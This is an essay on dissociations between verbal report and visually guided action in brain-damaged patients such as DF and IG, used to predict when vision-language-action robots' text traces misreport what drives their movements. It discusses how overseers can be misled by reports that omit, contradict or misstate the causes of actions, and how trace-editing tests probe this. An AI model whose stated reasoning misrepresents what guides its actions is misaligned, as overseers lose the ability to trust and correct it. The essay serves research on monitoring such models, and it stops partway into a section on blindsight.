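# What dissociations between verbal report and visually guided action predict for multimodal agents

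## Reports, actions and the information behind them

People use vision both to talk about the world and to move through it. Someone who can describe a cup can usually pick it up too, but brain damage can separate the two abilities. A patient known as DF could not say how a slot in front of her was tilted, yet she pushed a card into it without difficulty, as Milner recounts in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (2017). Some robots now produce words as well as movements, and the two don't always match. DeepThinkVLA is a model that writes a short plan and then moves a robot arm. When the plan is to release an object, the gripper closes nearly three times as often as it opens, as Karnik, Lee and colleagues found in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026).

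These mismatches are different. DF knew that she was posting a card, but her words lacked information that her hand used. The robot's text names one movement while its arm makes another. The same explanation might account for both: separate systems produce words and movements, and the system that produces words has no access to the information that guides the movements. If so, anyone who supervises a robot, a self-driving car or a screen-operating program by reading its text would have reason to expect the text to be misleading. Whether this explanation is right depends on what the human cases establish and how closely the models resemble people in this respect.

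A verbal report is what a person or a model says about what it sees, intends or has done. A visuomotor action is a movement guided by vision, such as reaching, grasping, steering or clicking. A hand movement can also serve as a report. According to Milner, DF did badly when experimenters asked her to keep her arm still and turn a hand-held plaque to match the slot. She was using the movement to tell them about the slot, whereas she could act on the slot itself. Similarly, a model that operates a computer may click by writing out a pair of coordinates. That text is an action, while a sentence about which button the model means to press is a report.

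### What a dissociation can show

A dissociation is a case in which one ability fails or errs while another, on the same stimulus, does not. On its own, it shows little. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces this worry to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who pointed out in 1955 that damage to the temporal lobes might impair visual discrimination and spare touch simply because vision is more fragile. Similarly, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones gives us no reason to believe in a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

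Teuber's remedy was to look for the opposite case as well. In a double dissociation, one patient does Task I normally and fails Task II, while another shows the reverse. HM and KF are a well-known pair from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat a string of digits but could not form new long-term memories. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case was strong evidence against the dominant theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory only through the short-term store.

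Even a double dissociation can arise from a single system. Suppose that one system does both tasks, and that performance on Task I holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. A patient who has lost 30 per cent of the system might score 95 on Task I and 70 on Task II, and a patient who has lost 80 per cent might score 5 and 20. The first patient does better on Task I than on Task II and the second does the reverse, even though the first outscores the second on both tasks. The psychologist Tim Shallice, whose argument Davies sets out, therefore required a crossover between patients, in which patient A outperforms patient B on Task I and B outperforms A on Task II. A single system with one pool of resources cannot produce this crossover, provided that having more of the system left never makes performance worse.

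The crossover does not rule out other explanations. Two tasks can use all the same components but depend on them to different degrees. Shallice also imagined two people with blind patches, one who sees at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and one with the reverse pattern. They form a perfect double dissociation, but it would be silly to conclude that the brain has one visual module for 9 degrees and another for 15. For Davies, the step from double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, which can favour one theory over another but cannot prove either. In *Discovering functionally independent mental processes* (1988), the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. This could not happen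 if each score only rose or only fell as a single underlying quantity increased.

When a robot's verbal reports are more accurate than its actions, a difference in task difficulty is often a plausible explanation. If a robot names a mug correctly but misses the handle by two centimetres when it tries to grasp it, this may show only that naming mugs is easier than grasping them.

### The ventral and dorsal streams

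The leading explanation of DF's case is anatomical. Visual signals reach the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, and spread from there along two main routes. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and the dorsal stream to the parietal lobe. In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that the ventral stream deals with what an object is and the dorsal stream with where it is. They drew on experiments with monkeys, which Baker and Kravitz review in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways* (2024). Damage to the parietal cortex made monkeys worse at choosing whichever of two covered food wells was closer to an object, while damage to the temporal cortex made them worse at choosing between two objects by appearance.

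Ten years later Melvyn Goodale and David Milner redrew the division. Goodale and Milner (2006) recall in *One brain* that two findings from 1990 prompted the change. The first was that DF could not report the width of a block but opened her fingers to suit it when she reached out. The second was from Hideo Sakata's group, which found neurons in the monkey's dorsal stream that fired when the animal grasped an object and were sensitive to the object's shape and size, so the dorsal stream carried information about more than location. In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992) Goodale and Milner suggested that the brain may compute one description of an object for recognising it and, independently, another for shaping the hand to pick it up. They assigned recognition mainly to the ventral stream and control of the hand to the dorsal stream.

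If what people can report about an object comes largely from the ventral stream, damage elsewhere should produce the opposite of DF's impairment, and such patients exist. In *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, Goodale, Meenan and colleagues (1994) compared DF with RV, a woman with damage to both parietal lobes, on the same irregular shapes. RV could tell the shapes apart but put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up, while DF showed the reverse. This is the crossed pattern Shallice asked for, although researchers dispute how cleanly the two abilities separate in either patient.

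Hardly anyone doubts that the two streams exist, but researchers disagree about how separately they work. Baker and Kravitz describe two networks with many connections to each other, and defend the division on the grounds that connections are denser within each stream than between them. Freud, Behrmann and Snow (2020), in *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, argue that the dorsal stream also contributes to the perception of objects, even when the task requires no movement. Milner himself holds that complex or delayed actions need information from the ventral stream. The brain is therefore a poor model for an agent whose language system is isolated from its action system. The two streams exchange a good deal of information, and we need to explain why that exchange fails in particular patients and tasks.

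### Models that produce words and movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements, often with text as well. Engineers usually start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large body of data to handle images and text. Many then add an action head, also called an action expert, which turns the backbone's internal states into movement commands. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a very large example, with a backbone of 552 billion parameters. The backbone brings general knowledge from its earlier training, while the action head learns control from scratch using robot demonstrations. The head uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they form a short run of motion.

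Some VLAs also write a reasoning trace, a text about the scene and the plan, before or after they act. In an example from Karnik and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA has to put a box of cream cheese in a bowl. It receives the instruction and two images, one from an external camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. It then produces a trace and a block of actions. In the trace, the arm "is now grasping the cream cheese" and should next place it in the bowl. This is wrong, because the arm has not yet picked anything up. The block of actions has ten steps, each with three numbers to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper.

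Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, express the design as a product of two probabilities:

$$P(A, R \mid V, L) = P(A \mid V, L, R)\,P(R \mid V, L)$$

Here $V$ stands for the images, $L$ for the instruction, $R$ for the trace and $A$ for the action. The model produces a trace from the images and the instruction, then an action from all three. The action can therefore depend on the trace, but the equation also holds if it doesn't, in which case $P(A \mid V, L, R)$ equals $P(A \mid V, L)$. Yin and colleagues use training to try to make the action depend on the trace.

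Robot models differ in how they connect words to movements. DeepThinkVLA has no separate action head; one network writes the text word by word and then produces all the movement numbers at once. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in two other models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a separate action expert receives the scene only through the backbone's internal states. The dorsal stream, by contrast, receives its own signals from the primary visual cortex. Even so, the text and the movement in these robots need not rest on the same information, because the backbone can pass the angle of a handle to the action expert without the text mentioning it.

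### Wrong reports, agreement and dependence

Suppose a self-driving car brakes because a child is standing at the kerb, and it also reports in text what it is doing. If the report is "slowing down", it omits the information that guided the braking. If it is "no pedestrians nearby", it contradicts that information. If it is "slowing for the amber light", and the car would have braked whatever the colour of the light, it gives a false cause.

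Each of these faults takes different evidence to establish. For an omission, someone has to show that the missing item affected the movement, for instance by deleting the child from the images and checking whether the car still brakes. When a person denies seeing something, the denial may not mean that they saw nothing. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, mention patients with extensive damage to the primary visual cortex who point accurately at things in the region where they are supposedly blind. A patient who says "I saw nothing" may have seen a little but less than they require before reporting it, a threshold psychologists call the report criterion. A false cause is the hardest fault to catch by reading, since it looks like an explanation and may fit everything the reader can observe. The only way to expose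 it is to vary the reported cause and find that the action stays the same.

Overseers will often check something simpler, namely whether the words match the movement. That is agreement, and it is easy to confuse with dependence:

- Agreement: the trace reads "close the gripper", and the gripper closes.
- Dependence: a researcher changes the trace to "open the gripper", leaves the images alone, and the gripper opens.

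Karnik and colleagues measure both agreement and dependence. To measure agreement, they identify stated intentions to grasp or release and check whether the robot's fingers then move more than 2 millimetres in that direction. To measure dependence, they use trace edits, replacing the trace while keeping the images fixed, and check whether the action shifts in the direction the new text calls for. The direction matters because if any change of wording, even to gibberish, redirected the arm, the text would be affecting the movement without guiding it.

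A model's words and movements can easily agree when they have a common cause. A model that learned both from demonstrations may write "grasp the mug" and grasp the mug whenever the image shows a mug within reach, even if the text plays no part in producing the movement. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for machines that act in the world, contains a similar warning that two outputs of one model can share the same bias, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The text can also influence the movement without the two agreeing. Changing "left" to "right" might shift the arm's path slightly to the right but still leave it well to the left.

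A faithful report names what produced the action, and agreement does not show that a report is faithful. When Karnik and colleagues replaced the mistaken claim about the grasp in the cream-cheese trace with a correct one, the action hardly changed, so the mistaken claim had little effect on it. A false claim that did affect the action would in one way be more useful, because an overseer could learn from it what the robot was acting on.

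The human cases suggest that if reports fail because words and movements have separate routes, models with a separate action head should often move accurately using information missing from their text, and editing their traces should change their movements little. In models that use one network for both outputs, the text should include more of the information that guides movement, and editing the trace should change the movements more. A model with a separate head whose movements reliably follow its edited text would count against this prediction, as would a single network whose words and movements disagree. The closing gripper in DeepThinkVLA, which uses one network, already fits the prediction poorly.

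## A patient who grasps shapes she cannot describe

In 1988, DF, aged 34, was taking a shower when carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater knocked her unconscious. The lack of oxygen damaged her brain. When she came out of her coma, she could not recognise common objects, or even the people close to her, by sight. She improved a little over the following weeks but never regained the ability to identify things by their shape (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014, *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*). Neurologists call this deficit visual form agnosia.

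Milner, Perrett and colleagues (1991) found in *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* that the patient's visual acuity, colour vision, intelligence and recognition of objects by touch were largely normal. She could also read many whole words, but she could not tell a triangle from a circle. She could draw an apple or a book from memory but could not copy a simple line drawing. She therefore still knew what shape an apple was, but she could not see the shape of an object in front of her.

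Her most obvious damage is to the lateral occipital cortex on both sides of the brain, a ventral-stream area that processes the shape of objects. Most of her primary visual cortex is intact. When she grasps something, brain scans show strong activity near the front of the intraparietal sulcus, a dorsal-stream region that helps control grasping. But her dorsal stream is also damaged, and this has become one of the main objections to the usual reading of her case.

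### Posting cards and picking up blocks

People who knew how badly DF saw were struck by how well she handled objects. If an examiner held up a pencil, she could not report its tilt, but when she reached for it she turned her hand on the way and grasped it properly. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues write in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* that informal observations like this led to the formal tests.

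In the slot task, DF posted her hand or a card through a slot whose tilt she could not report. The slot was in an upright disc, which the experimenters set at random angles. She reached from arm's length, and Milner notes that video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it left the start position, so she was not bumping the card against the disc and correcting it.

The other classic test, which Goodale and colleagues reported in 1991, used rectangular blocks that differ in width and length but have the same surface area. They are called Efron blocks, after the psychologist who devised them. Because the blocks also match in colour, texture and weight, DF has no other cue to the width. When people reach for an object, their finger and thumb open to a maximum well before contact, and this maximum is larger for wider objects. The relationship is roughly a straight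 line:

$$g = a + b\,w$$

Here $g$ is the widest opening of the hand, $w$ is the width of the object and $a$ is a constant. The slope $b$ measures grip scaling, which is how many millimetres wider the hand opens for each extra millimetre of object width. If $b$ is zero, the hand opens equally wide for every object. To test what DF could report about the same blocks, experimenters asked her to keep her hand on the table and show the width with her finger and thumb.

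In a later version of this experiment, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues compared DF with 24 healthy women, using blocks 2, 3.5 and 5 centimetres wide. Her slope was 0.38 when she grasped the blocks, against an average of 0.65 for the controls. When she estimated their widths, her slope was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, against 0.95 for the controls.

DF's dissociation seems unlikely to reflect the kind of difference in difficulty that makes a single dissociation weak evidence. The healthy women's openings followed the width more consistently when they estimated it than when they grasped the blocks, so estimating, the task DF fails, was not the harder one, at least for them.

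Her grasping is not quite normal. When Himmelbach and colleagues compared her early results with those of 20 new controls, her grip scaling for rectangular blocks fell within the normal range, but she was slightly worse at posting cards and chose less suitable places to grip irregular, pebble-like shapes. Whitwell and colleagues pooled several studies of Efron blocks and also found a modest deficit in her grip scaling. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a strong dissociation, meaning that the patient may be impaired on both tasks but the gap between them is abnormally large, whereas a classic dissociation requires one ability to be normal. A strong dissociation is enough to show that some information about width reaches her hand without being available for her report.

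DF's reports leave out shape. Milner and colleagues concluded that she seems to have no awareness of basic shapes. When an experimenter requires her to show a width with her fingers, her answer is wrong because she is guessing. The slot and block experiments give no evidence that she believes she sees a narrow block when the block is wide, or that she invents reasons for the way her hand moved.

### After a delay, and beside the object

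In an experiment published in 1994, Goodale and two colleagues showed DF a block, took it away and, two seconds later, asked her to reach out as if it were still there. Her grip no longer varied with the width of the block. Healthy people still open their hands wider for wider blocks after 30 seconds.

DF opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, and with her eyes closed she can show how wide 5 centimetres is as accurately as other people. She therefore doesn't have a general problem with memory or pretending. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale explain her failure with the missing block by saying that miming the grasp requires a memory of how the block looked. DF never saw its width in the way needed to remember it.

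She does much better if the block stays in view. In another of the 1994 tasks, she looked at a block and pretended to pick up an identical one 7.5 centimetres to its side. The original experimenters thought that this, too, had ruined her grip scaling. But Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, gave the task to eight new controls and found that DF's slope was within their range. A comparison with only eight people could have missed a moderate impairment, but her grip clearly varied with the width of the block she could see.

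Schenk and Hesse (2017) point out in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?* that the experimenters in the delay experiment removed the block as well as hiding it from view, so DF might have failed because she had nothing to grasp. This can't be the whole explanation, because her grip still scaled to the block's size when she mimed grasping beside it, where she also had nothing to grasp. In both tasks her fingers could touch the table, because the blocks were only a centimetre high. The main difference was whether she could still see the block.

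But some of her skills survive a delay. Hesse and Schenk had her post a card into a slot after various delays, and she made no errors. She failed only when she had to match the slot's angle without posting the card. In other experiments she was poor at pointing or moving her eyes to remembered targets, but Schenk and Hesse suspect that this is partly because healthy people remember positions relative to landmarks and DF cannot. A slot's angle can apparently still guide her hand after she stops seeing the slot, even though a block's width did not. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the dorsal stream keeps visual information for two seconds at most.

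### Does touch explain her grip?

Grasping also gives DF feedback that estimating does not, because every successful grasp ends with her fingers on the object and lets her feel how wide it is. Thomas Schenk based a challenge on this difference in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012). If DF sees widths poorly but still gets some information about them, she might use what she feels at the end of one grasp to adjust the next, in particular by learning where her finger and thumb end up relative to the edges she sees. Her success would then not require a separate, healthy visual system for controlling the hand.

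To test this, Schenk had DF look at a cylinder in a mirror and reach behind the mirror to the place where it appeared to be. He could put a matching cylinder there or leave the space empty:

- When a matching cylinder was always there, she scaled her grip normally.
- When there was never anything to grasp, her grip scaling vanished, although she could see the reflection just as well.
- When a cylinder was there on some trials only, her grip scaling looked much the same whether or not one was present.
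- When the cylinder was somewhere other than where it appeared to be, she did not scale her grip, although she could feel its true width.

Schenk concluded that touch was compensating for DF's poor perception of size. Milner, Goodale and their colleagues replied that a person who closes their fingers on empty air is miming. On their account, the dorsal stream can control a grasp in the normal way only if the movement ends in contact with something. Without contact, people rely on what they consciously see, and DF does not consciously perceive the object's width.

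Results from healthy people support this reply. In Schenk's experiment, the controls' slopes were steeper when they grasped at air, which made their movements look more like estimates. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues later tested 25 healthy people and found that removing contact also slowed their reaches and reduced the opening of their hands, just as openly pretending to grasp did. Schenk's evidence that occasional contact helps DF also had a statistical problem. He had compared the change in her slope with the change in the controls' slopes, and Whitwell and Buckingham (2013), in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, pointed out that a large drop in the controls' slopes might account for most of the difference.

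The two explanations make different predictions about touch that gives no useful information. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues therefore repeated the mirror experiment with a hidden cylinder that was always 4.8 centimetres wide, while the reflected one was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres wide. DF always felt something at the end of her reach, but it told her nothing about whether she had opened her hand by the right amount. The slopes for her and the 24 controls were as follows:

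| Task with cylinders | DF | Controls (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, matching cylinder | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Grasping behind the mirror, cylinder always 4.8 cm | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Estimating the width | 0.65 | 1.03 |

DF still opened her hand wider for wider reflections. The unchanging cylinder reduced the slope relating her grip to the reflected width no more than one would expect in a healthy person.

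The last row of the table is a problem, because DF could partly report the widths of these cylinders. She can see overall size, and a wider cylinder is also bigger overall. Schenk and Hesse object that her good grasping can't be a sign of a separate system if her estimates are just as good or better. Comparing her raw slopes for the two tasks is misleading, since the controls' slopes were also steeper for estimates than for grasps. Compared with the controls, DF was clearly worse at estimating and not detectably worse at grasping. The objection is still fair in one respect, because an experiment with cylinders cannot show that her hand uses information she is unable to report.

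Schenk and Hesse also argue that the result fits their account. If the cylinder always feels the same, everyone should learn to give less weight to what they see, so DF and the controls should decline together. DF's performance might also have benefited from the 38 grasps she had made with matching cylinders just before the unchanging one was introduced.

A second set of experiments, reported by Whitwell, Milner and colleagues in *DF's Visual Brain in Action II*, dealt with the problem of the cylinders. DF and 20 controls looked at Efron blocks in a mirror. DF's estimates of the blocks' widths were at chance, but when she reached for them, her grip followed the widths she saw, even though the hidden block was always the same middle width. The slope relating her grip to the seen width was again within the normal range.

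The same study tested two other ways feedback might have helped her. In one task, goggles blocked her vision as soon as her hand left the start button. She still scaled her grip to the block's width, so she was not relying on watching her fingers approach the block and adjusting them. In another, she picked up each block immediately after estimating its width. This gave her 30 opportunities to connect what she felt with what she saw, but her estimates remained at chance.

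Schenk's observation that DF loses her grip scaling when there is never anything to touch still holds. His explanation, that touch makes up for her poor sight of an object's width, looks less convincing, because her grip still scaled when touch gave her no information about that width.

### Damage to the dorsal stream

DF's early scans showed some damage where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, in the dorsal stream. Later scans showed damage there on both sides, along with shrinkage around the intraparietal sulcus. According to Schenk and Hesse, a 2013 study found that nearly every visual area it examined was thinner in DF than in healthy people, except the primary visual cortex and an area called MT. They question whether it makes sense to describe her as having selective damage to the ventral stream.

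Her movements are also impaired in ways that the early studies missed. In *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, Hesse, Ball and Schenk found that DF pointed inaccurately at targets away from the centre of her gaze, with either hand and on either side. Rossit, Harvey and colleagues confirmed this in *Impaired peripheral reaching and on-line corrections in patient DF*, using targets up to 20 degrees from the centre. Her errors grew with the target's distance from the centre, and her finger landed too close to the point she was looking at. This pattern is typical of optic ataxia, a disorder of reaching that follows damage to the dorsal stream. She was also poor at correcting a reach quickly when the target moved, even when she was free to move her eyes. Rossit and colleagues concluded that DF is no longer a suitable single case for testing whether perception and action are separate in the brain.

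Ganel and Goodale disagree, arguing in *Still holding after all these years* (2019) that her performance and the location of her lesions still reveal a clear contrast with optic ataxia. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale attribute her trouble reaching to the specific damage between the parietal and occipital lobes, and suggest that her poor grip in the periphery may result from misreaching. They cite another patient, MH, whose grip was abnormal when he had to reach into the affected part of his visual field but normal when the object was close enough to pick up without reaching.

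DF's parietal damage makes it harder to infer from her behaviour that her dorsal stream is intact, and it complicates her role as one half of a double dissociation. But it can't easily explain why her movements are more accurate than her reports, because damage to the system that controls movement should make her movements worse and narrow the gap. The gap has remained large over two decades of testing.

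### What guides her hand

At least three properties of objects guide DF's movements even though she can't report them: the width of a block, the angle of a slot, and the outline of a pebble-like shape, which determines where she can grip it securely. The evidence is strongest for width, because the Efron blocks rule out the most obvious alternative cues. This evidence comes from movements near the centre of her gaze that end in contact with something. She starts them while she can see the object or immediately after seeing it, and she doesn't need to see her hand on the way or feel an object of the right size.

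Another patient, JS, whose ventral-stream damage was closer to the midline of the brain than DF's, showed a similar gap between perceiving shapes and grasping them. But grasping an object well doesn't imply recognising it. DF can pick up a tool efficiently without choosing the part that suits its use, according to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*.

If a robot resembled DF, its arm would adjust to the width of a handle, but its text would leave the width out. If asked for the width, it would give answers no better than guesses. A robot that answered correctly would not resemble DF in this respect, because its language system would have had the information but not mentioned it.

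## Patients who describe a target correctly and miss it

People with optic ataxia have nearly the opposite problem to DF, who can shape her hand to fit objects whose shapes she cannot report. They can describe an object in plain view but miss it when they reach for it, although their arms work well enough without sight. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* (2025) notes that a patient who cannot reach a bunch of keys by sight may find it with their eyes closed if someone rattles the keys.

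Rudolph Bálint first described optic ataxia in 1909. Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh (2019), in *Definition*, define it as difficulty with visually guided reaching that basic faults of sight, movement or position sense do not explain. The damage is usually in the posterior parietal cortex, part of the dorsal stream, so Goodale and Milner paired the disorder with patient DF's case as a double dissociation supporting their two-systems view.

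The main group evidence comes from Perenin and Vighetto (1988), who filmed ten patients with damage to the parietal region on one side of the brain (three right, seven left). The patients reached to the wrong place, and they turned the wrist to the wrong angle when they tried to put a hand through a tilted slot. *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory* (Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh, 2017) says that such patients can usually show the slot's angle by turning the wrist without reaching towards it. DF shows the reverse pattern. Perenin and Vighetto also tested spatial perception in half of their patients, and concluded that the misses were not caused by seeing things in the wrong place.

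Some patients miss targets on one side of the visual field with either hand, while others miss mainly with one hand. Errors with only one hand are hard to attribute to vision, since someone who sees a cup in the wrong place should miss it with both. They might instead come from misjudging where the hand is, and they are in fact clearest when the patient cannot see the hand. Neither explanation is enough for MH, the patient whose grip was normal when he didn't have to reach. *Two visual systems re-viewed* (Milner and Goodale, 2008) reports that he points inaccurately only when he uses his right arm and the target is in the right half of his visual field.

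### Looking at the target, and looking away

Most of these patients reach well for things they look at directly. IG, a woman whose stroke damaged both parietal lobes, is a partial exception. McIntosh, Mulroue and colleagues (2011), in *Correlated deficits of perception and action in optic ataxia*, had her reach for a dot in the middle of a screen. When she looked straight at it, the spread of her landing points was 0.75 degrees of visual angle, compared with 0.50 for healthy controls. When she looked 8.8 degrees to the left or right of the dot, the spread was 1.47 or 1.64 degrees, more than twice that of the controls.

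People normally look at what they want to pick up, so the disorder can cause surprisingly little trouble in daily life. One patient whom Rossetti and his colleagues followed became a taxi driver after his stroke.

Grasping can fail even when the hand goes to the right place. Another woman with damage to both parietal lobes, AT, reached accurately towards plain cylinders but opened her fingers much too wide, and the opening had little to do with the cylinder's size. Jeannerod, Decety and Michel (1994), in *Impairment of grasping movements following a bilateral posterior parietal lesion*, found that she did much better with everyday objects of the same sizes, perhaps partly because she knew how big they usually are. She could also show an object's size with her fingers, whether she saw it in a mirror or only imagined it. So she could judge size by eye and open her fingers to match, but her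 judgement did not control her grasp of an unfamiliar cylinder.

### Why waiting helps

Healthy people point less accurately at a target they have to remember than at one they can see, but AT, a patient with optic ataxia, pointed more accurately after a delay. In *A paradoxical improvement of misreaching in optic ataxia* (1999), Milner, Paulignan and colleagues asked her to point to small lights. Her errors were large if she responded at once and much smaller if she waited five seconds.

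The two-systems view offers an explanation. If the dorsal stream keeps visual information only briefly, after a delay the hand has to rely on the ventral stream's memory of what the person saw. This memory guides a healthy person's hand less well than the dorsal stream does, but it guides AT's hand better because her dorsal stream is damaged.

Milner, Dijkerman and colleagues (2001), in *Grasping the past*, tested this explanation on IG's grasping. They used four blocks, 2 to 5 centimetres wide and equal in area, and placed them about 5 degrees to the right of the point she was looking at. In the delayed tasks she saw a block for three seconds, lost sight of it for five, and then either grasped it or, if the experimenters had removed it, pretended to. The table gives r², the share of the variation in her hand opening that the block's width accounts for:

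| Task | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the width with finger and thumb | 0.80 | not tested |
| Grasping at once | not tested | 0.08 |
| Grasping after the delay, block in view again | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Pretending to grasp after the delay, block gone | 0.66 | 0.40 |

IG could report a block's width, but the width had no reliable effect on her grasp when she reached immediately. She did well at pretended grasps, as the experimenters had predicted, whereas DF failed to mime a grasp after two seconds. IG's real grasps also improved after a delay, which surprised the experimenters. The block was back in view when she reached, so they had expected her to use her faulty current vision and do as badly as she had without the delay.

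IG may have been using her memory of the block even though she could see it. To test this, the experimenters secretly swapped the widest and narrowest blocks during the delay on some trials. Six healthy people always opened their hands to suit the block in front of them. When a narrow block had replaced a wide one, IG opened her hand wide, as if for the block she had seen earlier, though that condition had only six trials. When a wide block had replaced a narrow one, she did open her hand wide enough, presumably because she widened her grip as she reached.

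Waiting before reaching improves obstacle avoidance as well as accuracy at the target. MH ignored obstacles on his right when he reached with his right arm, but *Delay abolishes the obstacle avoidance deficit in unilateral optic ataxia* (2008) reports that he avoided them after a delay.

### Does the dorsal stream have no memory?

Schenk and Hesse think these results fit the two-systems view less well than they seem to. If IG's brain uses a ventral memory because it is better than damaged dorsal information, it should also use ventral information when she grasps immediately, but it does not. And when the blocks have changed, her ventral stream should have accurate information about the new block, so it is odd that she grasps as if for the old one.

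The preferred explanation for the results with exchanged blocks is that IG prepares her grasp when she first sees the block, holds the prepared movement through the delay and fails to update it. She is known to be slow to change a movement once it has begun. But if a person can store a prepared movement, a delay need not shift control to the ventral stream, and the two-systems view no longer explains why waiting helps.

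That leaves the improvement unexplained. Part of it may come from viewing time. IG had three seconds to look at the block before each delay, whereas in the immediate task she reached as soon as the block appeared. But viewing time cannot explain why she did better in the first session with the block gone than with it in view, though this difference did not recur in the second session.

Other evidence counts against the idea that the dorsal stream has no memory. Schenk and Hesse cite recordings showing that parietal neurons in monkeys stayed active for several seconds while the animals remembered a target. In people, one group of researchers could tell from parietal activity what someone had seen several seconds earlier. Another group found strong dorsal activity during both immediate and delayed movements, including in a patient with optic ataxia. Delay also does not help every patient in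 every respect. One patient's responses became more consistent on one side of the visual field, but errors in reach distance grew in most conditions. Even patients who improve usually still perform well below normal.

An experiment on healthy people used magnetic pulses to disrupt small areas of the brain. Pulses over a dorsal grasping area affected both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses over the ventral area that processes object shape affected only delayed ones. Milner takes this as evidence that delayed grasps need the ventral stream. Schenk and Hesse reply that the pulses altered the speed and timing of the hand's opening but not its maximum width, the usual measure of grip scaling.

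A weaker version of the theory, in which the dorsal stream can hold information with help from the ventral stream, is consistent with most of these findings. But it is much harder to test, because it does not specify what should happen when good ventral information enters a damaged dorsal stream.

### The quarrel over the double dissociation

Rossetti and colleagues begin a broader objection by pointing out that Milner and Goodale left out part of Perenin and Vighetto's graph when they reprinted it in a book. The original graph plotted ten patients' reaching errors separately for the left, centre and right of the visual field. The reprint omitted the central panel, where nine of the ten patients made hardly any errors. The tenth had several other impairments.

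The omission matters because researchers had tested these abilities in different parts of the visual field. DF guides her movements well in central vision, while patients with optic ataxia guide theirs badly in peripheral vision. The evidence that ataxic patients perceive normally came largely from central vision, where most of them also reach normally. When Rossetti and his colleagues tested perception in the affected part of the visual field, the patients were poor at judging position and orientation. DF also misreaches in peripheral vision.

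McIntosh and colleagues tried to compare IG's perception and movement under the same conditions. She looked at the centre of the screen or to one side and reached for a dot, which on a third of trials jumped to the left or right as her hand set off. When looking to one side, she redirected her hand successfully on only 21 to 35 per cent of jumps, whereas the typical healthy person did so on at least 95 per cent. In a separate task, instead of reaching, she pressed a button to show which way the dot had jumped. She made only two errors, but she was abnormally slow when the dot jumped far into the periphery.

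Across the six combinations of gaze and jump, the slower her judgements were, the worse she was at correcting her reach (r² = 0.94). McIntosh and colleagues suggest that both problems come from slowness in shifting attention, but they also explain how two separate faults could produce the same pattern. If she had lost fast corrections altogether and could make only late, deliberate ones, she couldn't start them until she noticed the jump, so a separate problem with attention would delay them too. An earlier study of a different patient found that pointing errors grew with distance from the point of gaze while the time taken to detect a target stayed fairly constant, which suggests separate faults. Six conditions in one patient can't settle whether there is one fault or two, but they show that accurate reports can hide a perceptual problem if nobody measures how long they take.

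Rossetti and his colleagues have also argued that the dorsal stream mainly corrects movements already under way. Milner and Goodale answer that patients with optic ataxia reach in the wrong direction from the start. The patients also misjudge how far to open the hand, which people largely settle before they move. This is a good reply to the claim about correction, but it does not solve the problem with comparing central and peripheral vision. On slow perceptual judgements, Milner and Goodale accept that the dorsal stream helps to direct attention and can therefore affect what people report. *Still holding after all these years* defends the contrast with DF specifically for the shape and orientation of objects, where the contrast is strongest.

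The closest comparison between the two patients uses blocks of equal area. DF's grip varies with the width of the blocks, but her estimates of width are at chance. IG shows the reverse pattern, with estimates that follow width and an immediate grip that does not. IG's blocks were off to one side both when she estimated their width and when she grasped them, so central vision cannot explain her good estimates. But DF showed her skill at grasping with objects near the centre of her gaze. Because the testing conditions differed so much, the patients' opposite results do not show that one visual stream is for perception and the other for action.

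### Information that does not reach the hand

IG's case remains informative even if that strict division is wrong. She could show how wide a block was, but she did not use that width to guide her hand when she reached for it. If slow attention is the cause, the information may arrive too late to guide her movement. A correct report therefore does not guarantee that the same information has reached the movement, or reached it in time.

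A robot with this fault would state the width and position of a handle correctly and still close its gripper in the wrong place. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, so a better test would supply the stated width and position directly to the part of the model that produces the movement. If the grasp improved, the model had the information but was not using it. If the robot still missed by as much, that would weaken the comparison with optic ataxia and make poor motor control a more likely cause.

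## Patients who respond to things they say they cannot see

DF and IG knew that there was a block in front of them, but people with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field. They can still point at things there, look towards them or guess what they are more accurately than chance. The damage is to the primary visual cortex, which supplies both the ventral and the dorsal streams. Each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on one side can leave a person blind to everything on the other, a condition called hemianopia.

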